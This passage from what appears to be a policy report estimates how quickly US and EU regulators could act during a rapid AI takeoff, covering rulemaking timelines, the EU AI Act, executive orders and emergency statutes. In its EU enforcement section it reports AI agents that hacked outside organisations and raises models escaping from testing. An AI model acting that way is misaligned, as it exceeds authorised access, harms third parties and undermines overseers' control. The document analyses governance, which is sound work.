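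The final rule goes through OIRA a second time before publication. The APA then generally requires a wait of at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. For major rules, the Congressional Review Act requires 60 days, counted from publication or from the day Congress receives the rule, whichever is later. OIRA decides which rules are major, mainly by whether their annual effect on the economy is $100 million or more. AI developers spend so much on computing that a rule delaying one large training run could reach that threshold.

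Agencies can waive these delays and skip the proposal if they find good cause, as they often do when they issue an interim final rule. GAO also describes a shortcut for uncontroversial rules, the *direct final rule*, which takes effect on a set date unless somebody submits an adverse comment, so a single AI company could stop one by objecting.

### The shortest lawful timetable

The next table adds up the time each step takes for a major rule. The "legal minimum" column counts only the waits that statutes or courts impose. The last column is a rough guess at how quickly an agency could finish with full White House support and staff working on nothing else.

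| Step | What sets its length | Legal minimum (days) | Hurried but plausible (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | The agency | 0 | 21 |
| White House review of the proposal | Executive order, with no minimum | 0 | 10 |
| Public comments | Court decisions and custom | 30 | 30 |
| Answering comments and revising the rule | The agency, under pressure from courts | 0 | 21 |
| White House review of the final rule | Executive order, with no minimum | 0 | 10 |
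| Delay before taking effect | Statute | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **152** |

Statute sets the length of only the final 60-day delay. A president could abolish White House review by signing an order, and a court might accept a comment period shorter than 30 days in an emergency. If the rule were not major, the final delay would fall to 30 days and the total legal minimum to 60 days.

For a major rule, however, even the legal minimum uses up a three-month takeoff window. To meet that minimum, the agency would have to publish its proposal on the first day, finish the final rule on the day comments closed and give companies no extra time to comply. The hurried version fits into a one-year window if the recognition lag is at most about seven months.

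Some rules need further steps. If a rule requires companies to submit information, as most AI safety proposals do, the Paperwork Reduction Act gives the White House budget office 60 days from the proposal to comment on the reporting requirement, though emergencies have a faster route. An executive order of January 2025 also directs agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. National security rules are exempt, which would give an agency in a hurry good reason to describe its AI rule as a national security rule.

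### How long rules have taken in practice

Three studies differ widely on how long an ordinary regulation takes. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) uses the oldest data. It tests the claim that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that rulemaking has almost stopped. The study covers every notice-and-comment rule that the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife, proposed from 1950 to 1990.

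The other two studies cover expensive rules from across the government. One analysed 361 major rules from 71 agencies and sub-agencies, and was published in *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) summarises the consumer group Public Citizen's findings from more than 20 years of official data.

| Study | Rules covered | Start of the count | Time to final rule |
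|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, proposed 1976–1990 | Published proposal | 40% within 200 days, 65% within a year, 90% within about two years |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First listing in the government's regulatory agenda | Median of 401 days |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, to 2016 | First listing in the agenda | Average of 2.4 years, or 4.4 years with an advance notice |

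Much of the disagreement comes from when each study starts counting. The regulatory agenda is a list, updated twice a year, of the rules agencies are working on. A rule can appear there long before its agency publishes a proposal, so the last two studies include much drafting time that Yackee and Yackee leave out. Yackee and Yackee also include many routine rules, while the other two studies cover only expensive ones, which need more analysis and attract more opposition.

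The gap between 401 days and 2.4 years is harder to explain this way, because both studies start from the agenda and "economically significant" means roughly the same as "major". Much of the gap is probably because the first figure is a median and the second is an average. In the Cato Institute's sample, 34 rules took between five and ten years and six took more than ten. Those 40 rules took at least 230 years in total, which adds almost eight months to the average for all 361 rules but has little effect on the median. The sample also includes 22 rules that agencies issued with no proposal and before any listing in the agenda. Without them, the median rises to 440 days.

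The two organisations drew opposite conclusions, which fit their politics. Public Citizen wanted faster protection for workers and consumers, while the *Regulation* article argued that agencies already faced too few barriers. But their numbers are compatible. A typical major rule took a little over a year from its first listing, and a substantial minority took far longer.

How long a rule takes depends heavily on the agency. The Environmental Protection Agency's air office typically needed two and a half years for a significant rule, while the agency that runs Medicare needed just over one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, averaged 12.5 years for its economically significant rules, according to Public Citizen. Industry nearly always strongly resists OSHA's rules, and AI developers would probably do the same to a rule that restricted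 them. A new AI office would also lack the Medicare agency's long practice at issuing rules every year.

The fastest rules are a better guide to a takeoff than typical ones, because the government would presumably treat the work as urgent. Yackee and Yackee found that until 1975 the Interior Department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them. It followed the same basic procedure as today, so the APA itself does not make rulemaking take a year. But those rules were much simpler. The National Park Service's final rules averaged 849 words in the earlier period and 4,014 in the later one, partly because the agency had begun to answer comments properly.

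Political priority also speeds up rulemaking. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act and the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and the Obama administration finished 61 major rules under them by the end of 2012. The Cato Institute article treats this as proof that regulators can move quickly when they want to. The volume is impressive, but many of the rules still came one or two years after the laws passed.

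All three studies measure only rules that agencies finished, which makes the process look more reliable than it is. About 12% of the Interior Department's proposals after 1975 never became final rules. The studies also stop at 2016, when Public Citizen thought delays were getting worse. Economically significant rules finished in 2015 had taken an average of 3.4 years, compared with 3.8 years for those finished in early 2016. The increase may partly reflect an administration clearing old projects before it left office, since a rule delayed for eight years raises the average only when it is finished. The GAO review runs to January 2025, but it counts rules and doesn't measure how long they took. Two recent rules on computer security give a better idea of how the process works now.

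### Cyber incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on March 15, 2022. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to decide exactly which companies and incidents the law would cover, and the reporting duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

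The statute gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA nearly met the first deadline, publishing its proposal on April 4, 2024. It allowed 60 days for comments, then added 30 after people asked for more time, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*.

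A final draft reached the White House almost 27 months after comments closed on July 3, 2024. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule that would fit better with other reporting laws. In August 2025, two months before the deadline for the final rule, the government moved the expected date to May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported.

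CISA then scheduled town hall meetings for March and April 2026 to hear from the public again. It could not hold them then because the Department of Homeland Security's funding had run out, and it expected the final rule to be delayed too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It held the meetings in June and by July was aiming to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

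OIRA received the final rule on October 1. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) noted that OIRA has often cleared such drafts within a few weeks. But *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on November 10. By then, more than four and a half years had passed since the president signed the law, and only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA. A major rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, so private companies are unlikely to have to file any reports before 2027.

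CIRCIA had the advantages of an agreed policy, deadlines set by Congress and an agency that already knew the subject. But the deadlines had little force, because nothing happens automatically when an agency misses one. Somebody has to sue, and a court that agrees will usually just set a new date. The 90 days in the Kill Switch Act are about a fourteenth of the time Congress allowed for CIRCIA, and the department knows the Act's subject less well than CIRCIA's agency knew its own. Congress could avoid such delays by putting the essential duties in the statute, with a start date that applies whether or not the agency has finished its rule.

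### Identity checks for cloud customers

The second rule began on January 19, 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, when he ordered the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, which made their attacks harder to trace. The White House's executive order, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, relied on emergency powers over foreign economic threats.

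The Department of Commerce had 180 days, until July 2021, according to SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers*. It missed that deadline and in September published an advance notice asking for information, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). It published the actual proposal 28 months later, on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29 (Department of Commerce, 2024).

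By then the rule had become relevant to AI safety. President Biden had issued an order on AI in October 2023, and the proposal would also have required cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A government might badly want this information in a takeoff, because developers without their own data centres have to rent computing power.

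The department has not finished the rule. *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*, from the technology policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists it as being at the same stage since comments closed in April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from the tracker AGORA, lists it as proposed but not final. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the AI reporting part of the rule. The identity checks came from Trump's own order, but they have not advanced either.

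Most of this delay did not come from the required procedure. The comment period took three months, and a final rule would have had to wait at most two months before taking effect. The department spent far longer deciding what to propose and then whether to go ahead. It was also acting under a declared national emergency, and the APA exempts rules that involve a foreign affairs function from notice and comment. The department might therefore have been able to skip that process if the order had not called for a proposal.

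The same department can move much faster. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, requiring overseas data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The rule became public on November 16 and took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What AI could speed up

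Agencies could use language models to make rules faster during a takeoff, since the models can already write long documents and sort large numbers of comments. In the hurried timetable above, drafting the proposal and answering comments take 21 days each. If AI tools cut each step to two days, the total would fall from 152 days to 114. Most of the remaining time would be waiting periods required by law, which no drafting tool can shorten.

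More time could be saved on a typical rule, because the legal minimum is a much smaller part of the total time. How much more depends on why rules take so long, which is poorly understood. In Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, the Berkeley law professor Dan Farber lists three possible causes (technical difficulty, procedural requirements and politics), but he knew of no hard evidence about their relative weight.

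He could measure only formal White House review, which took up about 6% of the total time for economically significant rules, or around seven weeks of a two-and-a-half-year process. That figure leaves out informal negotiations beforehand and any extra work agencies do because they expect a difficult review. Still, abolishing the formal review would not make ordinary rulemaking fast.

AI is best suited to the technical and procedural work. It could write a first draft, search for conflicts with existing rules, estimate costs under different assumptions and group thousands of comments by argument. Agencies now write long preambles that partly summarize and answer comments, and a model can draft those parts in minutes.

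Some agencies have started using AI to review their regulations. In July 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to find regulations that could be repealed. The housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. One employee said the tool had sometimes wrongly flagged regulations as going beyond their statutes.

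The Transportation Department planned to go further and draft new rules with Google's Gemini, ProPublica reported in January 2026. Its general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told staff that rules only had to be "good enough". Thirty days would be very quick by the standards of the studies above, but it was a target, and ProPublica did not describe any completed rule that had come out sooner. Agencies have much less experience using AI to answer comments on a contested rule, where a mistake is more likely to matter in court.

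A judge reviewing a rule checks whether officials considered the evidence and had reasons for their decision. If an AI model invents a source or misses a strong objection, the agency may save a few weeks, but a court may strike down the rule. Officials would therefore have to check the model's output carefully, which limits the time saved unless models are more reliable than the staff they help. They may well be by the middle of a takeoff, but many agencies would still need time to approve and install the newest models, and some of the best might not be public.

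Any agency using a frontier model to regulate frontier AI would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be relying on a product of one of the companies it regulates. In a takeoff, it would also have to worry about whether the model was trustworthy. Running the same draft through models from competing developers would help with the conflict of interest, but less with trustworthiness if the models had similar flaws.

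A language model could not have prevented most of the delay in the two cyber rules. It could not have restored the Department of Homeland Security's funding, persuaded companies to accept a broad reporting duty, or made the Commerce Department decide that it wanted identity checks for cloud customers. Better analysis might have brought some of those decisions forward, but officials were free to make them sooner and did not.

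Opponents of a rule can also use AI. Comments are already easy to produce in bulk. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Software can remove duplicates fairly easily, but thousands of distinct, well-argued technical objections are harder to deal with, and a company could now generate those overnight. The agency would have to find and answer every material point among them, and any it missed could become grounds for a lawsuit.

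## Laws that apply in stages: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages over the following six years, which lawyers call *phased application*. Stages that have already begun give officials standing powers they could use in a takeoff. Later stages are less dependable because legislators can change their start dates. In July 2026 they postponed many of the Act's most demanding duties by 16 months.

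### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on April 21, 2021. Under the EU's ordinary procedure, the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the same text. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, more than three years after the proposal. It is an EU *regulation*, which applies directly in all 27 member states and is more like an American statute than an American regulation.

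The slow pace gave legislators time to cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for and had no rules for these models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. If they had passed the Act within a year of the proposal, they would have needed a second law to cover the technology most likely to cause a takeoff.

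The table gives the dates as of December 2026. "High-risk" systems help make sensitive decisions about people or serve as safety components in products.

| Applies from | What begins | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Same |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | Same |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission can enforce the model rules; duties to label deepfakes and disclose chatbots | Same |
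| December 2, 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps | Not in the original Act |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Same |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 |
| August 2, 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems that public authorities use | Same |

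Under the Act, companies had to comply with the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2026. If a takeoff had begun in autumn 2025, these duties would have been in force, but nobody could have enforced them.

### Why legislators phase laws in

Companies need time to adapt and authorities need time to set up enforcement, as Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* explains. The high-risk rules also depend on technical standards. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and European standards bodies work out what that means in practice. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies, but without them it has to guess what compliance requires. A distant start date also makes it easier for legislators with doubts to vote for a law.

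But a delay helps only if people use the time, and many in the EU did not. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name a single contact point for enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission that they had, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Phasing also gives companies a reason to release products early. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will be exempt unless the maker significantly changes their design. But AI companies update their products so often that many of these exemptions may not last long.

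Legislators postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months. On METR's present trend, AI time horizons would grow about 22-fold during that delay.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the dates

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, on November 19, 2025. Parliament adopted its amendments on March 26, 2026, and the agreed text on June 16. The Council adopted the text on June 29. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

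In the final text, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Critics thought the delay would harm the public. A spokesman for the campaign group Finance Watch warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowing it (Euronews, 2025).

The Commission had proposed a kind of trigger clause, under which the duties for uses such as hiring would begin six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but this gave up a way to start the duties early without a new law. Even so, six months' notice would have been too long for most takeoffs.

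The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate sexualised images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children around New Year 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an "urgent need" for the ban, but it applied only from December 2, 2026, about eleven months after the scandal and 128 days after the Omnibus entered into force. Eleven months is a fairly favourable result for ordinary EU lawmaking, since the ban had wide support and could be added to a bill already under way.

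### Colorado's repeated delays

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite reservations, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to rewrite it failed in 2025, and legislators pushed the date back to June 30, 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in court, with support from the US Justice Department. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to compliancehub.wiki. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that Polis signed a replacement on May 14, less than seven weeks before the new effective date, so the 2024 law will never take effect.

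The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the old requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The legislature next meets ten days after the law takes effect, so it could postpone the law again before then only in a special session.

Colorado and the EU both changed their AI laws shortly before a deadline, after some companies had already paid to prepare. The EU lost much less because its bans and model rules had already begun. The Omnibus left those standing, though it softened a duty to train staff in AI. Colorado had set one date for almost everything, so it had no rules already in force. Legislators who expect pressure for delay should put the most important duties in the earliest stage.

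### What the Commission can do to a model

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It has sole authority over these rules, so it does not need the agreement of 27 national regulators (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It can demand documents, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

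Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission), the Commission can also "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could use these powers in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

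The Commission would normally start by demanding information and evaluating the model. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in which it can accept commitments and make them binding. Before requesting a restriction or recall, it generally must give the provider at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*.

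The right-hand column below is a rough guess at how fast the Commission could act if it made the case a top priority and skipped the dialogue.

| Step | Legal minimum (days) | Hurried but plausible (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and receive them | 0 | 10 |
| Evaluate the model | 0 | 21 |
| Hear the provider | 14 | 14 |
| Adopt the request to restrict or recall | 0 | 7 |
| **Total to the request** | **14** | **52** |
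| Prepare preliminary findings if the provider refuses | 0 | 21 |
| Wait for the written reply | 21 | 21 |
| Adopt the fine | 0 | 21 |
| **Total to the fine** | **35** | **115** |

A cooperative company might therefore withdraw a model within a three-month window, but a fine for a defiant one would probably come too late.

The implementing regulation gives the Commission a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. The regulation sets no minimum wait, so a determined Commission could conceivably issue an order within two weeks.

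The Commission has never imposed interim measures under the AI Act, and comparable cases are slow. In 2019 it imposed them on the chipmaker Broadcom 112 days after opening a competition case. That was its first use of the power in 18 years. A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures under the AI Act, because the Commission wrote that power into its own procedural rules, and the two articles of the Act on which those rules rest do not mention it.

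Those rules also show how long secondary legislation takes in the EU. The Commission was already drafting them on December 2, 2025, according to *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They entered into force on August 10, 2026, more than eight months later and eight days after the powers they govern took effect.

The first cases have moved at an ordinary pace. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In mid-October, twelve weeks after the disclosure, the office was still investigating OpenAI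 and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers began.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market and largely exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Hugging Face breach might therefore fall outside it, for the same reasons it might fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act reaches models that escape from testing. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act extends, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

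In a takeoff driven by unreleased models, a developer could argue that the Commission had nothing to recall. The Commission could still act against the developer's released models, but that would cost the developer European revenue without stopping its work on the unreleased ones in Texas.

### Faster ways to make EU law

The EU has two main ways to pass new rules quickly. One is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission. Parliament gets no vote. The Council decides by qualified majority, which usually means at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can block a measure.

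The Council used Article 122 when energy prices soared after Russia cut gas supplies. On September 14, 2022, the Commission proposed a cap on the revenues of some electricity producers and a levy on the windfall profits of fossil fuel companies. Ministers agreed on September 30, and the regulation entered into force on October 8, 24 days after the proposal. The revenue cap applied from December 1, 78 days after the proposal. An Article 122 measure on AI could therefore become law well within three months, but it would need a much shorter compliance period to fit a two-week window.

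The larger difficulty is whether AI would qualify. Article 122 gives severe problems in the supply of products, especially energy, as a particular reason for action. As with Britain's emergency regulations, an attack on the power grid would fit more easily than a dangerous training run, which might happen while the economy was booming. Parliament also defends its role in lawmaking, and in 2025 it sued the Council for using Article 122 to create a €150 billion defence loan scheme.

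The other route is Parliament's *urgent procedure*, which keeps the ordinary division of power but lets Parliament vote without waiting for a committee report. A majority of Parliament must agree to use it. The Council must still approve the same text, so the procedure is fast only if governments already broadly agree.

The "stop-the-clock" directive of 2025 also changed the dates of existing laws. On February 26, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the EU's rules on corporate sustainability. Parliament agreed on April 1 to treat the proposal as urgent and passed it two days later by 531 votes to 69. The Council approved it on April 14, and it entered into force on April 17, 50 days after the Commission proposed it. The Digital Omnibus took five times as long, partly because it changed much more than dates.

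### Could the EU bring a date forward within three months?

The EU could probably change the Act's dates legally, but it would need an amending law because the dates are in the Act itself. That law could be very short. Suppose officials recognise a takeoff 21 days after its first credible sign, and the Commission publishes a one-page amendment a week later. If Parliament and the Council matched the pace of the stop-the-clock directive, the amendment would enter into force on day 78. Companies would then have 12 days to comply before the end of a 90-day window.

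Bringing a date forward at that pace would be hard because companies would lose time to comply, whereas most of them wanted the extra time the 2025 directive gave them. Companies could argue in court that they had relied on the published dates, although EU judges can accept such a change if the public interest is strong enough.

The Commission has no obvious shortcut. It can change some details of the Act through *delegated acts*, but not the dates on which the Act applies. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object before a delegated act takes effect. Either can extend that period by three months, and it ends early if both say they will not object. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) amends EU product laws to add emergency procedures, which have applied since May 29, 2026, but the AI Act is not among those laws.

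Even if an amendment brought the remaining stages forward, it would achieve little, because none of them was designed for a takeoff. The August 2027 stage covers models released before August 2025, which are already far behind the frontier. The high-risk stages mostly concern ordinary uses and products, and bringing them forward would not give companies the missing standards any sooner.

Legislators would do better to spend those 50 days extending the existing model rules to powerful systems that companies use only internally. That would be more controversial than changing a date, and it would work only against companies with staff, computers or customers in Europe. But the AI Office already has powers to inspect and restrict models, and it could use them from the amendment's first day.

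## Executive orders and the emergency statutes behind them

A US president can issue an executive order as soon as it is drafted, without a vote, public comment or a minimum wait. Whether the order binds an AI company depends on the statute behind it. The order on frontier AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not require companies to do anything. President Biden's order of October 2023 did require developers to report on their models, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial production.

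### What a signature changes at once

An executive order normally takes effect when the president signs it. It binds officials who work for the president, and they can lose their jobs if they ignore it. An order can create a task force, move staff to a new problem or change what agencies buy, all on the same day. It cannot override a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided.

An executive order also cannot create duties for a private company on its own, because the Constitution gives the president no general power to regulate business. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because Congress had not authorised it. British ministers also lacked the legal authority they needed over the Scunthorpe furnaces in 2025, so they recalled Parliament.

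The president usually binds companies through an executive order that delegates a statutory power to a department, which then issues a rule, a subpoena or a licence requirement. Companies have to obey what the department issues, so its date matters more to them than the date the president signs the order.

Orders are also easy to undo. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing another one, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

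### The order of June 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos to only a small group of organisations, because it could find and exploit serious software flaws on its own. According to Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the White House to change course. Until then, the administration had resisted almost anything that might slow AI companies down.

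Officials had an order ready by May 21. Technology executives had gathered at the White House to see it signed when Trump cancelled the signing, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," Trump told reporters. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from several executives, while the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) mentions Trump's concern about competition from Chinese models. The cancelled draft reportedly asked developers to show the government their models up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut this to 30 days.

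| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from signature |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic limits the release of Mythos | About 8 weeks before |
| May 21 | Trump cancels the signing | 12 before |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 0 |
| July 2 | First set of tasks due, including a cybersecurity clearinghouse | 30 |
| July 14 | White House announces the clearinghouse | 42 |
| August 1 | Framework for reviewing models due | 60 |
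| August 4 | Companies meet in Washington to review a draft of the framework | 63 |

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a review of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order bars the use of the section on this review to create any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. According to a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the government gets no veto and developers keep control of their release dates.

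Officials seem to have come close to their deadlines. The 30-day tasks included issuing cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies and setting up the clearinghouse, a joint effort with companies to find and fix software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE twelve days after it was due, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), though officials may have been working on it privately before then.

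It is harder to tell whether they met the 60-day deadline for the framework. A White House official told reporters on August 3 that it "was complete by the deadline", according to The Next Web. But Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others travelled to Washington the next day to review the "current draft". Both accounts could be true if officials had finished their own text and companies could still ask for changes. The government would then have met its deadline without having a working system. The White House has refused to publish the framework, and the capability threshold is classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains, so outsiders cannot say when the first review under it began.

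About four months passed between the limited release of Mythos and that meeting. Officials and executives spent the first two months settling what the president would sign, and agencies spent the next two carrying it out. A three-month takeoff starting at the release would have ended before the companies saw a final framework, even though the framework was voluntary and needed no rulemaking.

### How much the review would help in a takeoff

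Like the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU's AI Act, the order does little about models that a developer keeps for its own research, because the 30 days count back from a planned release. The developer can still ask the NSA whether a model under development is covered, which would at least tell officials that it exists. The threshold also depends on hacking skill. A model that speeds up AI research would probably be good at hacking too, but the order gives officials no reason to measure its research skill.

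A developer may also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers refuse, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if reviews are too short to find the risks. The order came with no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from their existing budgets.

Companies may feel less free to refuse than the order's text suggests. Arnold & Porter noted that the order doesn't mention any consequences for staying out, which leaves agencies room to create them. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, expected that companies could come to treat the review periods and the tier of trusted partners as compulsory. A company that sells to the government or needs its permission to export has good reason to cooperate.

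There is some evidence that this has happened. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei calls this "like a secret regulatory regime". This is one journalist's account, and VandeHei does not say which models these were or what would have happened if a developer had released one anyway. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which went well beyond anything in the June order.

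If these reports are right, the government can already delay some releases within days. But this secret pressure depends on officials and companies staying on good terms, and outsiders can't check whether it works.

### The 2023 order and its unfinished rule

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make certain companies report to the government within 90 days. Developers of the most powerful models had to describe their training runs, their protections for the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the models' safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement for model developers applied mainly to training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any known model had used.

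The department appears to have met the deadline. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* cites announcements on the department's social media accounts that it was requiring reports by January 29, 2024, 91 days after the order was signed. The department published hardly any details. Still, this is the best American example of an executive order quickly creating a binding duty for AI developers, and it took almost exactly as long as the three-month window.

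Work on a permanent rule went much more slowly. On September 11, 2024, 317 days after the order, the department proposed that companies report every quarter on any large training runs they planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The comment period closed in October. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, 448 days after Biden issued it, and the department never finished the rule.

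Quarterly reports would have been of limited use in a fast takeoff. A developer could file one in the first week of a three-month window and not owe another until the window was closing. The department expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies, so it could have written to each one whenever it needed information. The rule would have been more useful for standardizing the questions and keeping reports coming under less interested officials, but it was not finished in time to do either.

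Revoking the order did not change the statute behind it, the Defense Production Act. A president could ask for the reports again without going to Congress, as long as the Act was in force.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the government direct industry during the Korean War. It has since broadened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times, to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under government guidance, officials can use the Act's main powers against cyberattacks and catastrophic disasters, so a takeoff would probably qualify if officials could point to such a danger.

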